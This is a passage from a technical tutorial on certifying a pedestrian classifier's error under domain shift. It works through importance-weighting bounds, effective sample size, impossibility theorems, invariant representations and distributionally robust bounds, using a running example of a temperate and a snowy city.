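0.30 × 5.04% + 0.70 × 0.63% ≈ 2.0%

The estimate meets the 1% claim, but the bound does not. Labelling more scenes without snow would not bring the bound down to 1%, because the 95% limit of 4.5% on the error rate in snow contributes about 1.4% by itself. With the same error rates, the developers would need more than 10,000 labelled snowy scenes to reach 1%, and their 100,000 unlabelled temperate scenes contain only about 2,000. Uncertainty in the share of snow matters much less. A count from 100,000 northern scenes gives that share to within about 0.3 percentage points, which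 changes the estimate by less than 0.01 points.

### Variance and effective sample size

The variance of the weighted estimate is

Var(ε̂_w) = (E_S[*w*² · ℓ] − ε_T²) / *n*

Because the weight is squared, rare inputs with large weights can dominate the variance. In the running example, E_S[*w*² · ℓ] is 225 × 0.0004 + 0.51 × 0.0046, or about 0.092, and the standard error is 0.30 percentage points. The four errors in snow account for about 97% of the variance.

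Suppose instead that errors were rare and equally likely at every weight. The variance would then be about E_S[*w*²] times that of an ordinary error rate from the same number of scenes. This motivates the usual formula for the *effective sample size*, the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision:

*n*_eff = *n* / E_S[*w*²]

With the snow weights, E_S[*w*²] = 0.02 × 15² + 0.98 × 0.714² = 5, so the 10,000 labelled scenes have an effective sample size of 2,000. The actual precision is lower than that figure implies because errors are more common in snow, where the weights are large. About 1,000 labelled northern scenes would give the same standard error of 0.30 points. An assurance case that quotes an effective sample size should therefore also state where the errors occurred.

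### The bound with a second moment

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turn the variance into a bound. They measure the difference between the domains by the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an order α. Its exponential form is

d_α(T‖S) = [∫ P_T(*x*)^α / P_S(*x*)^(α − 1) d*x*]^(1/(α − 1))

For α = 2, this is E_S[*w*²], the second moment of the weights. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the largest weight *M*. Since the weights average 1, their variance is d₂ − 1.

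If one uses only the fact that no weighted loss exceeds *M*, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of *M* · √[ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)] around the weighted estimate. In the running example, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 20.4 percentage points and the bound is 21.3%. Cortes and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality instead, which takes the variance into account. For a single classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ:

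ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε̂_w + 2*M* · ln(1/δ) / (3*n*) + √[2 · d₂(T‖S) · ln(1/δ) / *n*]

The largest weight now appears in a term that shrinks as 1/*n*, and only the second moment appears under the square root. For the snow weights, the terms are 0.93%, 0.30% and 5.47%, which add up to a bound of 6.7%.

Most of the remaining looseness comes from replacing E_S[*w*² · ℓ], which is about 0.092, with E_S[*w*²], which is 5. This treats the classifier as if it were wrong on every scene. The general form of the theorem corrects for this by using

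E_S[*w*² · ℓ²] ≤ d_(α+1)(T‖S) · ε_T(*h*)^(1 − 1/α)

in place of d₂. As α increases without limit, the right-hand side becomes *M* · ε_T(*h*). The unknown target error is then on both sides of the inequality, and solving for it gives a bound of 2.8%. This is close to the 2.0% from the binomial limits, which are tighter because they use the separate counts for the two conditions.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on the second moment, so this dependence does not come only from their method of proof. When the hypothesis class contains a classifier that is always wrong, there is some fixed positive probability that the largest deviation in the class is at least √[(d₂ − 1) / (4*n*)]. For the snow weights, this bound is one percentage point. The guaranteed probability is only about 0.1%, so the result is more informative about the rate at which errors shrink than about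 a typical test.

A recent result for sequential testing also depends on the sum of squared weights. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves high-probability limits on importance-weighted risk for a parameter chosen from the data, such as an alarm threshold. With a suitable setting, the limits hold at all sample sizes at once, so developers could add labelled scenes and stop when the limit is low enough, which an ordinary binomial limit does not allow.

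### Unbounded weights

Many pairs of distributions have no largest weight. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, gives the example of two almost identical normal distributions, with the same spread and means 0.05 standard deviations apart. Their ratio grows without limit in the tail, so a bound that contains *M* is infinite. But the second moment of the weights is e^0.0025, about 1.0025, so 10,000 scenes have an effective sample size of about 9,975.

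Cortes and colleagues prove a bound for such cases that requires only a finite second moment. It holds for all classifiers in a class at once:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε̂_w + 2^(5/4) · √d₂(T‖S) · [(*p* · ln(2*n*e/*p*) + ln(4/δ)) / *n*]^(3/8)

Here *p* is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. Because the exponent is 3/8 rather than the usual 1/2, halving the added term takes more than six times as many scenes instead of four times as many. With *p* = 1 and the second moment of the snow weights, the term is still 47 percentage points at 10,000 scenes.

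If the second moment is infinite, the method can fail completely. For normal distributions, the second moment is infinite when the source's standard deviation is no more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a two-dimensional classification task in which both domains were mixtures of two normal distributions. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, weighted training converged fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the average test error was close to 50% even after training on 5,000 points, and it varied greatly between runs.

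They give two reasons for such failures. If the target is much more spread out than the source, a few extreme source points receive enormous weights and outweigh all the others. If the target lies far from the source, a sample will probably contain no point with a substantial weight. The weighted estimate is then close to zero for any event and for its opposite. This would be dangerous in an assurance case, because the classifier would appear to make almost no errors in the target domain. Developers can check for this problem by averaging the weights over the source sample. An average far below 1 means the sample has missed inputs that matter in the target domain.

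Dividing the weights by their sum hides this warning without adding the missing information. Cortes and colleagues explain that although normalized weights can't exceed 1, the estimate becomes biased and one weight can still dominate it.

### Weights on whole images

Weighting whole images removes the need to assume that snow is equally difficult in both cities. Under covariate shift and overlap, the weights would account for snowdrifts, low sun and every other difference in the images. But the domain classifier's result limits how useful the weights can be, even if the developers know them exactly.

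Suppose the domain classifier is wrong on 5% of scenes in each city. The scenes that it labels northern make up 95% of the target domain and 5% of the source domain, so the average weight of such source scenes is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The average weight of the other source scenes is 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

E_S[*w*²] ≥ 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 18.05

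The 10,000 labelled scenes have an effective sample size of at most about 550. The developers could therefore get similar precision, without assuming covariate shift, by labelling about 550 northern scenes. If a better domain classifier were wrong on only 1% of scenes, the maximum effective sample size would fall to about 100.

| | Weights on snow | Weights on whole images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 15 | at least 19 |
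| Second moment of the weights | 5 | at least 18.05 |
| Effective sample size | 2,000 | at most about 550 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.93% | depends on the image weights |
| Largest weight times source limit | 9.5% | at least 12% |
| Hoeffding bound | 21.3% | at least 25.8% |
| Second-moment bound | 6.7% | at least 10.8% |
| General form, α without limit | 2.8% | at least 1.8% |
| Two exact binomial limits | 2.0% | not available |

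The minimum values for the Hoeffding bound and the two bounds below it assume a weighted estimate of zero, the most favourable case. None of the bounds in either column reaches 1%.

Image weights are large partly because they depend on every difference between the cities, even the lettering on shop signs. Grouping images by a recorded condition averages the weights within each group, which cannot increase their second moment. The developers must therefore choose between a coarse description, which needs a strong assumption about errors within each group, and a fine one, which leaves few effective scenes. They could try an intermediate description, such as snow with low sun, but if the sun is low in a tenth of the snowy temperate scenes, only 20 labelled scenes show both. Even with no errors in those 20 scenes, the upper limit on the error rate is 14%.

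### Estimating the weights

Computing weights for images requires estimating a density ratio, whereas a count in each city is enough for snow. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, estimating the two densities separately and dividing them tends to work poorly because density estimation is hard. Researchers therefore usually estimate the ratio directly.

One way is to use the domain classifier. If it is trained on equal numbers of scenes from each city and outputs accurate probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

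*w*(*x*) = Pr[northern | *x*] / Pr[temperate | *x*]

A domain classifier output of 0.99 gives a scene a weight of 99, and an output of 0.999 gives it a weight of 999. A difference that hardly affects the classifier's accuracy can therefore change the scene's weight tenfold.

Kernel mean matching weights the source scenes so that the weighted averages of many smooth functions over them match the functions' averages over the target scenes. It needs no explicit formula for the densities, but the result depends on which functions the developers choose to match.

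Direct ratio fitting trains a function *r*(*x*) to approximate *w*(*x*). Least-squares importance fitting, for example, minimizes the average squared difference, which expands to

E_S[(*r* − *w*)²] = E_S[*r*²] − 2 · E_T[*r*] + E_S[*w*²]

The middle term uses the weighting identity E_S[*w* · *r*] = E_T[*r*]. The last term does not depend on *r*, so developers can minimize the sum of the other two using unlabelled scenes from both cities.

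High dimensionality causes two problems. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* points out that the weight function is a probability density relative to the source, so estimating it is as hard as estimating any density, which is very hard in high dimensions. The second problem remains even when the weights are known exactly, because their second moment is the product of the second moments for each independent feature. Suppose images have 1,000 independent, normally distributed features whose means each differ between the cities by 0.1 standard deviations. The second moment is then e^0.01 for each feature and e^10, or about 22,000, for all 1,000 together. The effective sample size of 10,000 scenes would be less than one.

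### How errors in the weights enter the bound

If the developers use estimated weights ŵ, their estimate no longer averages the target error. The difference is

|E_S[ŵ · ℓ] − ε_T(*h*)| = |E_S[(ŵ − *w*) · ℓ]| ≤ √E_S[(ŵ − *w*)²] · √ε_S(*h*)

A valid bound has to include this difference. The theorem by Cortes and colleagues for weights other than the true ratio has a corresponding term. In the running example, the estimate of 0.93% is 0.07 percentage points below the claimed limit, and √ε_S is about 0.07. This inequality keeps the difference within that margin only if the root-mean-square error of the weights is about 0.01 or less, for weights that average 1. Image weights that range up to 19 or more are very unlikely to be that accurate, and the developers have no true weights to check them against.

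Theorems that bound the error of estimated density ratios depend on further assumptions, for example about the complexity of the ratio function. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proves such bounds with high probability for its estimator. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses importance weighting to control risk in a new domain and proves finite-sample bounds when the weights are known and bounded. It leaves a guarantee for estimated weights to future work.

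Clipping is a common remedy for very large weights. It replaces *w*(*x*) with min(*w*(*x*), *B*) for some cap *B*, which reduces the variance but also reduces the estimate:

E_S[min(*w*, *B*) · ℓ] = ε_T(*h*) − E_S[max(*w* − *B*, 0) · ℓ]

If the developers capped the snow weight at 5, the estimate would drop from 0.93% to 0.53%, apparently well within the claim. But the cap would discard two-thirds of the northern snow, or 20% of the target domain. Without further information about errors in snow, a valid bound would have to treat the classifier as wrong on all the discarded snow and would exceed 20%. Capping is safer when the large weights are artefacts of the estimation. Cortes and colleagues found that capping weights in their training task made no difference until they capped the largest 1%, which made performance worse.

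*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) adapts least-squares fitting to estimate the clipped ratio directly. If the developers know an upper limit on the complexity of the function class they fit, the estimate is close to the true clipped ratio with high probability. This makes the weights easier to estimate, but an assessor still has to account for the part of the target domain where the ratio exceeds the cap.

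### Doubly robust weighting

A second model can compensate for some of the error in the weights. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, study a method that combines a density-ratio estimate with a preliminary regression model. The same idea can be applied to a frozen classifier. Let *g*(*x*) be a model that predicts the probability that the classifier is wrong. The developers average *g* over the unlabelled target scenes and then use the weighted source errors to correct it:

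ε̂_DR = average of *g* over target scenes + average of ŵ · (*e* − *g*) over labelled source scenes

where *e* is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. If the developers obtained ŵ and *g* from separate data, the expected error of this estimate is E_S[(ŵ − *w*) · (ℓ − *g*)]. It is zero if either the weights or the error predictions are exact, and it is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors. Two moderately good models can therefore give a much better estimate than either would alone.

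The second model, *g*, is hard to build because it has to predict the classifier's mistakes. If the correct label of each image is certain, ℓ is always 0 or 1. A model that assigns every image the average error probability of 0.5% then has a root-mean-square error of about 0.07, the same factor as in the bound for ordinary weighting. To do better, *g* has to recognize which images the classifier gets wrong.

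Lee and Ma's theorem concerns the squared error of a newly trained regression model. Its leading term is four times the product of the two models' errors, and further terms cover sampling and the complexity of the model class. One of the sampling terms is

4 · (1 + C_dr) · (2 + C_rf) · √[2 · ln(3/δ)] · (1/√*n*_S + 1/√*n*_T)

where C_dr and C_rf are the largest values that the estimated ratio and the preliminary model can take. With C_dr = 15, C_rf = 1 and the sample sizes of the running example, it is about 7.2. Since all predictions lie between −1 and 1, the squared error can never exceed 4, so the bound is vacuous. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that the errors of the two models multiply.

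### Which ratio conditions determine the rate

The largest weight and the second moment also matter when developers train a new model. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright studied kernel ridge regression, a method that fits a smooth function to data. According to Lee and Ma's summary of the results, if the density ratio is bounded, the ordinary method with a suitable amount of smoothing is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, a version with truncated weights is optimal. Truncation does not worsen the rate here because the function's smoothness provides some information about inputs with few source examples. A frozen neural network has no such guarantee about where its errors lie.

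Smoothness can even make transfer possible when the density ratio is infinite. Kpotufe, in *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning*, measures the relationship between the domains by a transfer exponent γ. For every target input *x* and radius *r* between 0 and 1, the source must satisfy

Pr_S[within *r* of *x*] ≥ C · *r*^γ · Pr_T[within *r* of *x*]

If the source covers a plane and the target lies on a line in that plane, the density ratio is infinite, but γ is only 1. The source still has points close to every target input, and those points are informative if nearby inputs have similar label probabilities.

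Kpotufe's slides give the best worst-case rate in terms of γ, the smoothness α of the label probabilities and a number *d*₀ that depends on the difficulty of the target task. Under this rate, *n*_S source labels count as much as *n*_S^(*d*₀/(*d*₀ + γ/α)) target labels, apart from constants. If *d*₀ = 4, α = 1 and γ = 4, 10,000 source labels count as much as about 100 target labels. Unlabelled data improve only the constants. The developers in the running example could use this result to judge whether to collect more temperate data, but it does not give an upper limit for their classifier. It also requires a distance measure under which nearby images have similar labels, and distance between raw pixels is a poor candidate.

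### Certificates that allow for refusal

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, examine how much information about the weights a method needs to certify an error rate. The model may leave some inputs unanswered, but the operator requires it to answer at least a given share of target inputs and to be wrong on at most a given share of its answers. The method either certifies both limits with a stated confidence or returns a refusal.

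Their preprint compares three levels of knowledge about the weights. If the developers know the weights exactly, certification is possible given enough data and some margin from the limit of what the model can achieve. If they know only an upper limit on the weights, no method achieves the corresponding rates for all distributions, however large the samples. Certification is possible again if they fix in advance a set of groups that describes the shift exactly. The method then includes an explicit allowance for errors in the estimated weights. The snow weights have this structure, with two groups.

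The allowance greatly reduces how often the method issues a certificate. Liu and colleagues tested the methods in 1,024 simulated settings. The method issued a certificate in 583 settings with exact weights, but in only 8 with estimated group weights. None of these certificates was violated. A plug-in method without a joint guarantee broke its limits by a statistically significant amount in 662 settings. Liu and colleagues' method issued no certificate on a question-answering task whose source and target were different text collections.

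They also found that the overall effective sample size poorly predicted how many labels certification required. In one family of simulations, its rank correlation with the required number was 0.026, compared with 0.936 for a measure based only on the weights of inputs that the model answered. The four snow errors in the running example have a similar effect, since the precision depends on the size of the weights that affect the result.

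## Theorems on what cannot be guaranteed without target labels

The bounds so far depend on either the joint error λ or covariate shift, and the developers in the running example can check neither without labelled northern scenes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift cannot replace either a small λ or a small distance between the domains. The proofs cover every algorithm that has only labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

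### A small distance with a large target error

In their simplest example, all inputs lie between 0 and 1, at multiples of ξ = 2/23. The source inputs are the six odd multiples, from ξ to 11ξ, which are equally likely and all have the label 0. The target inputs are the six even multiples, from 0 to 10ξ, and all have the label 1. The class H contains the threshold classifiers, which output 1 below some threshold and 0 at or above it.

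Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains, so none can have two different label distributions. Each domain has a perfect classifier, with a threshold of 0 for the source and 1 for the target. The distance between the domains is small because two threshold classifiers disagree on an interval, and any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. The paper gives the distance as roughly ξ and the joint error as roughly 1 − ξ. For six points per domain, an exact count gives an HΔH-divergence of 1/3, or 1/6 when halved, and a joint error of 5/6.

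A classifier that is right on every source point must have its threshold at ξ or below, so it is wrong on at least five of the six target points. With a threshold of 0, it is wrong on all six, and the distance theorem gives 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which is exactly its target error.

With 1,000 alternating points per domain, half the divergence would be 0.1%. Developers who left out λ would calculate a target error bound of 0.1% for a classifier that is wrong on at least 99.9% of target inputs.

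### Two labellings behind the same data

To turn the example into a theorem, Ben-David and colleagues keep the inputs and source labels fixed and consider two target labellings: *g* labels every target point 1, and *g*′ labels every target point 0. Both labellings satisfy covariate shift, and both give the same probability distribution over labelled source samples and unlabelled target samples.

Any classifier's target errors under *g* and *g*′ add up to 1. Therefore, for every sample size, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1/2 in at least one of the two tasks of choosing a classifier that is wrong on at least half the target domain.

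The theorem is about learning, but the argument also applies to certifying a frozen classifier. If the classifier's target error is 10% under *g*, it is 90% under *g*′. A method that calculates an upper limit from the available data cannot distinguish the two cases, so its limit must be at least 90% to be reliable in both.

### Which assumptions are enough

A second theorem covers the case where λ is small but the distance is large. Together with the distance theorem from 2006, the two results settle all three pairs of assumptions:

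| Assumptions | Do they guarantee a target error close to the best in H? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and a small distance | No |
| Covariate shift and a small λ | No |
| A small distance and a small λ | Yes, with or without covariate shift |

The proof for a small λ uses two tasks in which reweighting has opposite effects. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs lie only between 0.9 and 1. Half the divergence is 0.9, the same as the minimum in the running example.

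Ordinary training picks a threshold of 0.7, which is wrong only on the tenth of source inputs above 0.9. Reweighted training gives all the weight to the source inputs above 0.9, where the label is 1, and picks a threshold of 1. The target errors then depend on labels that the developers do not have:

| | Target labels are all 1 | Target labels are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
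| Reweighted training | 0% | 100% |
| Joint error λ | 20% | 10% |

In this simple form, the right-hand task violates covariate shift, because the same inputs have the label 1 in the source. The proof removes the violation by making source and target points alternate above 0.9, as in the earlier example. An assessor who matched the samples interval by interval and then calculated the reweighted classifier's weighted error would get 0% in both tasks.

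### Why the weighting identity still holds

When covariate shift and overlap hold, the weighting identity gives the target error exactly, without λ. The examples above lack overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving each missing point a very small source probability restores overlap without changing the phenomenon.

Suppose the source domain in the first example gives the even points a total probability of one in a million. Their importance weights are then a million, and 10,000 labelled source examples have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Ten million examples would include about ten and reveal which labelling is correct, but would again be too few if the total probability were one in a billion. A large enough sample size exists for each problem of this kind, but no single sample size is enough for all of them. The identity describes the limit of infinite data,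 which the finite test in an assurance case cannot reach.

A known upper limit on the weights excludes these extreme cases. If the developers also know the weights themselves, the bounds by Cortes and colleagues apply at a stated sample size. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) studied the harder case in which an algorithm must learn from samples how the domains differ, and found that the required number of examples grows without limit as the input space gets larger.

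### Images that never repeat

Lecture slides by Ben-David (2012), *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, give the result as a formula. Let *X* be a finite set of possible inputs, and let *s* and *t* be the numbers of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. Covariate shift holds, no importance weight exceeds 2, and a known class with a VC dimension of 1 contains a perfect classifier for the target. Even so, no algorithm can reach a target error of ε with probability 1 − δ on all such problems if

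*s* + *t* < √[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |*X*|]

Suppose a random half of the inputs have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0. The source covers all inputs evenly, and the target covers only one of the halves. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfect on the target, but the difficulty is finding out which answer is correct. The algorithm's only evidence is a target input that also appears in the labelled source sample. The sample size needed for such a match grows with the square root of the number of inputs, as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for a probable match among 365 days.

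For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the 10,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled target scenes of the running example are too few if *X* has more than about 14 billion members. Five greyscale pixels with 256 levels each have 1.1 trillion possible combinations, which would require almost a million examples. Each further pixel multiplies the requirement by 16, so a ten-by-ten-pixel image would require more than 10^120 examples.

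Camera images practically never repeat pixel for pixel, so the two samples have no images in common. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues draw the related conclusion that when the input space is much larger than both samples, any set of labels on them is consistent with the covariate shift assumption. Even labelled northern scenes could not strictly refute the assumption, because none would have an identical temperate counterpart, but they could show that the classifier's error had changed.

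The hardness result still allows some useful guarantees. Ben-David and Urner show that most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and that the labelled source sample need be no larger than in ordinary learning. The largest weight times the source error is also still a valid bound, but it would support the 1% claim only if no weight exceeded about 1.6, and the weight for snow is 15.

Smooth labels offer another way out. Ben-David presents a bound for a classifier that gives each target input the label of its nearest source example. For inputs with *d* features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *m* labelled source examples, its expected target error is at most

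2 · opt + φ(*L*) + 4*L* · (√*d* / *C*) · *m*^(−1/(*d* + 1))

Here opt is the lowest achievable target error, and φ(*L*) is an upper limit on the share of inputs near which the label probability changes faster than *L* per unit of distance. *C* is the smallest ratio of source to target probability over a family of regions. With only two features, *L* = 1, *C* = 1/15 and 10,000 labelled examples, the last term is about 3.9, so the bound is vacuous. With 1,000 features, a million times as many examples would reduce the term by only about 1.4%.

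### Learned features

The developers might compare the cities using features from a network's later layers, which may no longer contain irrelevant details such as shop signs. Some methods also train the network to produce invariant features, which have the same distribution in both domains, so the measured distance can fall to zero.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a small example that the target error can still be large. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect in both domains, so λ is zero.

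Now let the feature be *x* + 1 for source inputs and *x* − 1 for target inputs. The feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the label is 1 when the feature is above 1/2 in the source and when it is below 1/2 in the target. For each feature value, any classifier that uses only this feature is wrong in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1. The transformation reduces the distance to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1.

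Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for cases where the labels have different frequencies in the two domains:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²

The Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS between the source and target distributions lies between 0 and 1. The bound applies when this distance is at least as large for the label distributions as for the feature distributions.

For example, suppose a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path in 1% of temperate scenes and 3% of northern ones. If the features are perfectly invariant, this formula shows that the source and target errors add up to at least 0.19%. A direct count raises that minimum to 2%, because a classifier that uses invariant features predicts "pedestrian" equally often in both cities, while the true frequencies differ by two percentage points. With a source error of 0.5%, the target error would be at least 1.5%, and the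 developers' claim would be false. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In their own example it gives zero, while the true sum is 1.

Their experiments with three collections of digit images, which differed in how often each digit appeared, agree with the theory. They trained a network to classify digits while producing features that would confuse a domain classifier. Target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data continued to improve.

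Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain why the covariate shift assumption can hold for images but fail for their features. Many different images can have the same feature value, and the label probability for that value is an average over those images. A feature might record the outline of a shape but not its texture, so people and snow-covered bins get the same value. If bins make up a larger share of such shapes in the northern city, the probability that such a shape is a person is lower there, even though any given image would have the same label in either city.

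In their example, each input has two coordinates, and the label is 1 when the vertical coordinate is positive. The source covers the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and the target covers the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains, and a classifier can use either one to label every source input correctly. A classifier that uses the vertical coordinate is also right on every target input, but one that uses the horizontal coordinate is wrong on all of them. The source labels and the unlabelled target inputs give no reason to prefer one coordinate to the other.

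Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting classifiers to a fixed set of features can never increase the HΔH-divergence or reduce λ. They also derive a different bound, the sum of three terms: a weighted source error, a penalty for target inputs with too little source density, and a term for the information the features lose. The last term, which they mark "Unobservable", is zero if the features retain enough information to reconstruct the image, but such features cannot improve the overlap between the domains.

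### What unlabelled scenes can test

The labelled source scenes come from the joint distribution P_S(*x*, *y*), and the unlabelled target scenes come from P_T(*x*). Neither sample depends on P_T(*y* | *x*), the label distribution for a given target image. If two possible northern cities differed only in that distribution, any test on these data would be equally likely to raise an alarm in both. A test of the covariate shift assumption with a 5% false alarm rate would therefore detect a real violation only 5% of the time.

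| Quantity | What the developers can learn without target labels |
|---|---|
| Change in the inputs | They can detect a difference, but failing to find one does not prove that the inputs are alike |
| Overlap | They can find target scenes unlike any in the source sample, but cannot rule out rare kinds that neither sample contains |
| Covariate shift | Nothing |
| Joint error λ | Only that it is at least the lowest source error in H |

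The classifier's answers and confidence scores on northern scenes do not change this, since the classifier calculates them from the images.

Recent theory builds a test of the inputs into the guarantee. In the model defined by *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), an algorithm compares source and target inputs and may refuse to produce a classifier. It has to accept, with high probability, when the two input distributions are identical. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give efficient algorithms of this kind for some classes of neural networks that output a number. They make no assumption about the distribution of target inputs. If the algorithm accepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the network's target error is at most

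(lowest source error in the class) + λ + ε

where the errors are root-mean-square errors and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. A refusal would warn the developers that the northern images differ in a way that matters to the method. But acceptance still leaves λ in the guarantee. For example, the test would accept two cities with identical images but different rules for labelling people who push bicycles.

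### Whether the worst cases matter

An engineer could reply that real streets do not alternate between opposite labels and are not chosen to defeat the classifier. Some evidence supports this. Johansson and colleagues cite results for a network that was trained on plain handwritten digits and then tested on digits on top of colour photographs, a task in which overlap fails completely. Earlier studies still reached a target accuracy above 55% with source data alone, above 80% when they added unlabelled target images, and above 95% with target labels. Adaptation therefore helped a great deal without any guarantee, but the remaining gap of roughly 15 points is far more than the developers in the running example could tolerate.

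Their claim is also much easier to break than the theorems might suggest. If the labelling rule changed so that seven more correct answers in every 10,000 became errors, the weighted estimate would rise from 0.93% to the 1% limit. Such a change could happen without an adversary.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over a prior distribution of possible tasks, each consisting of a source, a target and a labelling. The best algorithm assigns each target input its most probable label given the samples. For two classes, the expected error of any algorithm is at least *U*²/4 + *e*², where *U* is the average remaining uncertainty about a target label, in bits, and *e* is the lowest achievable expected error.

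Suppose the developers consider *g* nine times as likely as *g*′ in the first example. If they follow *g*, their expected error is 10%, and the lower bound is about 6.5%. More data of the same kind would not change these odds, because both labellings produce the same samples with the same probabilities. In the framework of Dong and colleagues, the inputs can provide evidence about the labelling only if the prior already links the two. The prior therefore has to come from knowledge of the application, and an assessor would need to see the reasons for it.

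The labelling process is one source of such knowledge. The developers could ask the northern labelling team to relabel temperate scenes and count the disagreements with the original labels. If the team relabelled about 4,300 random scenes without a disagreement, the developers could conclude with 95% confidence that the teams differ on fewer than 0.07% of temperate scenes. This check would not cover situations that occur only in the north.

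A physical argument could supplement the count. If an image clearly shows a person in the path, the correct label doesn't depend on the city, so under a common labelling rule concept shift can affect only ambiguous images. But people would have to look at a sample of northern images to estimate how many are ambiguous, and they could label the sample at the same time.

Labelled tests from earlier expansions would provide more direct evidence. They could measure concept shift and provide evidence that the true labellings are simple enough for a restricted class of models. Even if the error had stayed within the predicted limit in each of 20 earlier cities, and the new city were a random draw from the same population, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability that the new city's error exceeds its predicted limit would be about 14%.

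## Guarantees that cover a set of possible target domains

The developers cannot determine the classifier's error rate in the northern city from unlabelled scenes. They could instead set a limit on how far that city may differ from the temperate one, then calculate the classifier's highest possible error rate in any city within that limit. Statisticians call the distributions within the limit an uncertainty set, the limit its radius, and the calculated maximum a distributionally robust bound. Calculating the bound requires no target data, but the bound holds only if the target domain lies inside the set.

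### The chi-squared bound

One measure of the difference is the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the importance weights:

χ²(T‖S) = E_S[(*w* − 1)²] = E_S[*w*²] − 1

Let *e* be 1 when the classifier is wrong about a scene and 0 when it is right. The weights average 1 over the source, so subtracting the constant ε_S from *e* changes nothing in the second step below:

ε_T − ε_S = E_S[(*w* − 1) · *e*] = E_S[(*w* − 1) · (*e* − ε_S)]

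By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of *w* − 1 is √χ², and that of *e* − ε_S is √[ε_S · (1 − ε_S)]. Therefore:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + √[χ² · ε_S · (1 − ε_S)]

The bound also covers concept shift if *w* is the density ratio for an image together with its label. Under covariate shift, *w* reduces to the weight of the image.

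The snow weights have a second moment of 5, so χ² is 4. The bound is 14.6% with the observed source error of 0.5%, and 16.5% with the 95% upper limit of 0.63%. The two binomial limits gave only 2.0% for the same change in snow, because they used the direction of the shift. A bound of 1% would require a divergence of at most 0.002, which would allow the share of snowy scenes to rise from 2% to only about 2.7%.

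A better proof could not lower the 16.5% bound, because the set contains a target domain with that error rate. In that domain, every kind of scene the classifier gets wrong is about 26 times as common as in the source, and all other scenes are 16% rarer. The error counts in snow make such a target implausible if the domains differ only in snow, but the bound cannot take those counts into account because the radius limits only how far the target is from the source, not which scenes become more common.

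### Certificates for trained networks

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, derive a similar bound from the Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1:

H² = ½ ∫ (√P_S − √P_T)²

Their proof treats the square root of each density as a vector of length 1. The cosine of the angle between the source and target vectors is 1 − H², so a limit on the distance is a limit on the angle, and this restricts how far the error can rise. For a radius ρ that is not too large:

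ε_T ≤ ε_S + 2(1 − ρ²) · √[ρ²(2 − ρ²) · ε_S(1 − ε_S)] + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · (1 − 2ε_S)

The formula uses only the source error, so it applies to any network, including the exact version on the vehicle. The table compares it with the chi-squared bound and with the simplest choice, total variation, which is half the d₁ of the first distance theorem. All the bounds use a source error of 0.63%. The figures for whole images assume, as before, a domain classifier that misclassifies 5% of scenes in each city.

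| Distance | Value for the change in snow | Bound for the change in snow | Bound for whole images | Largest value that supports 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 4 | 16.5% | at least 33% | 0.002 |
| Hellinger | 0.31 | 24.4% | at least 87% | 0.015 |
| Total variation | 0.28 | 28.6% | at least 91% | 0.0037 |

If pedestrians on kicksleds never appear in the temperate city, the chi-squared divergence is infinite, while the other two distances remain finite.

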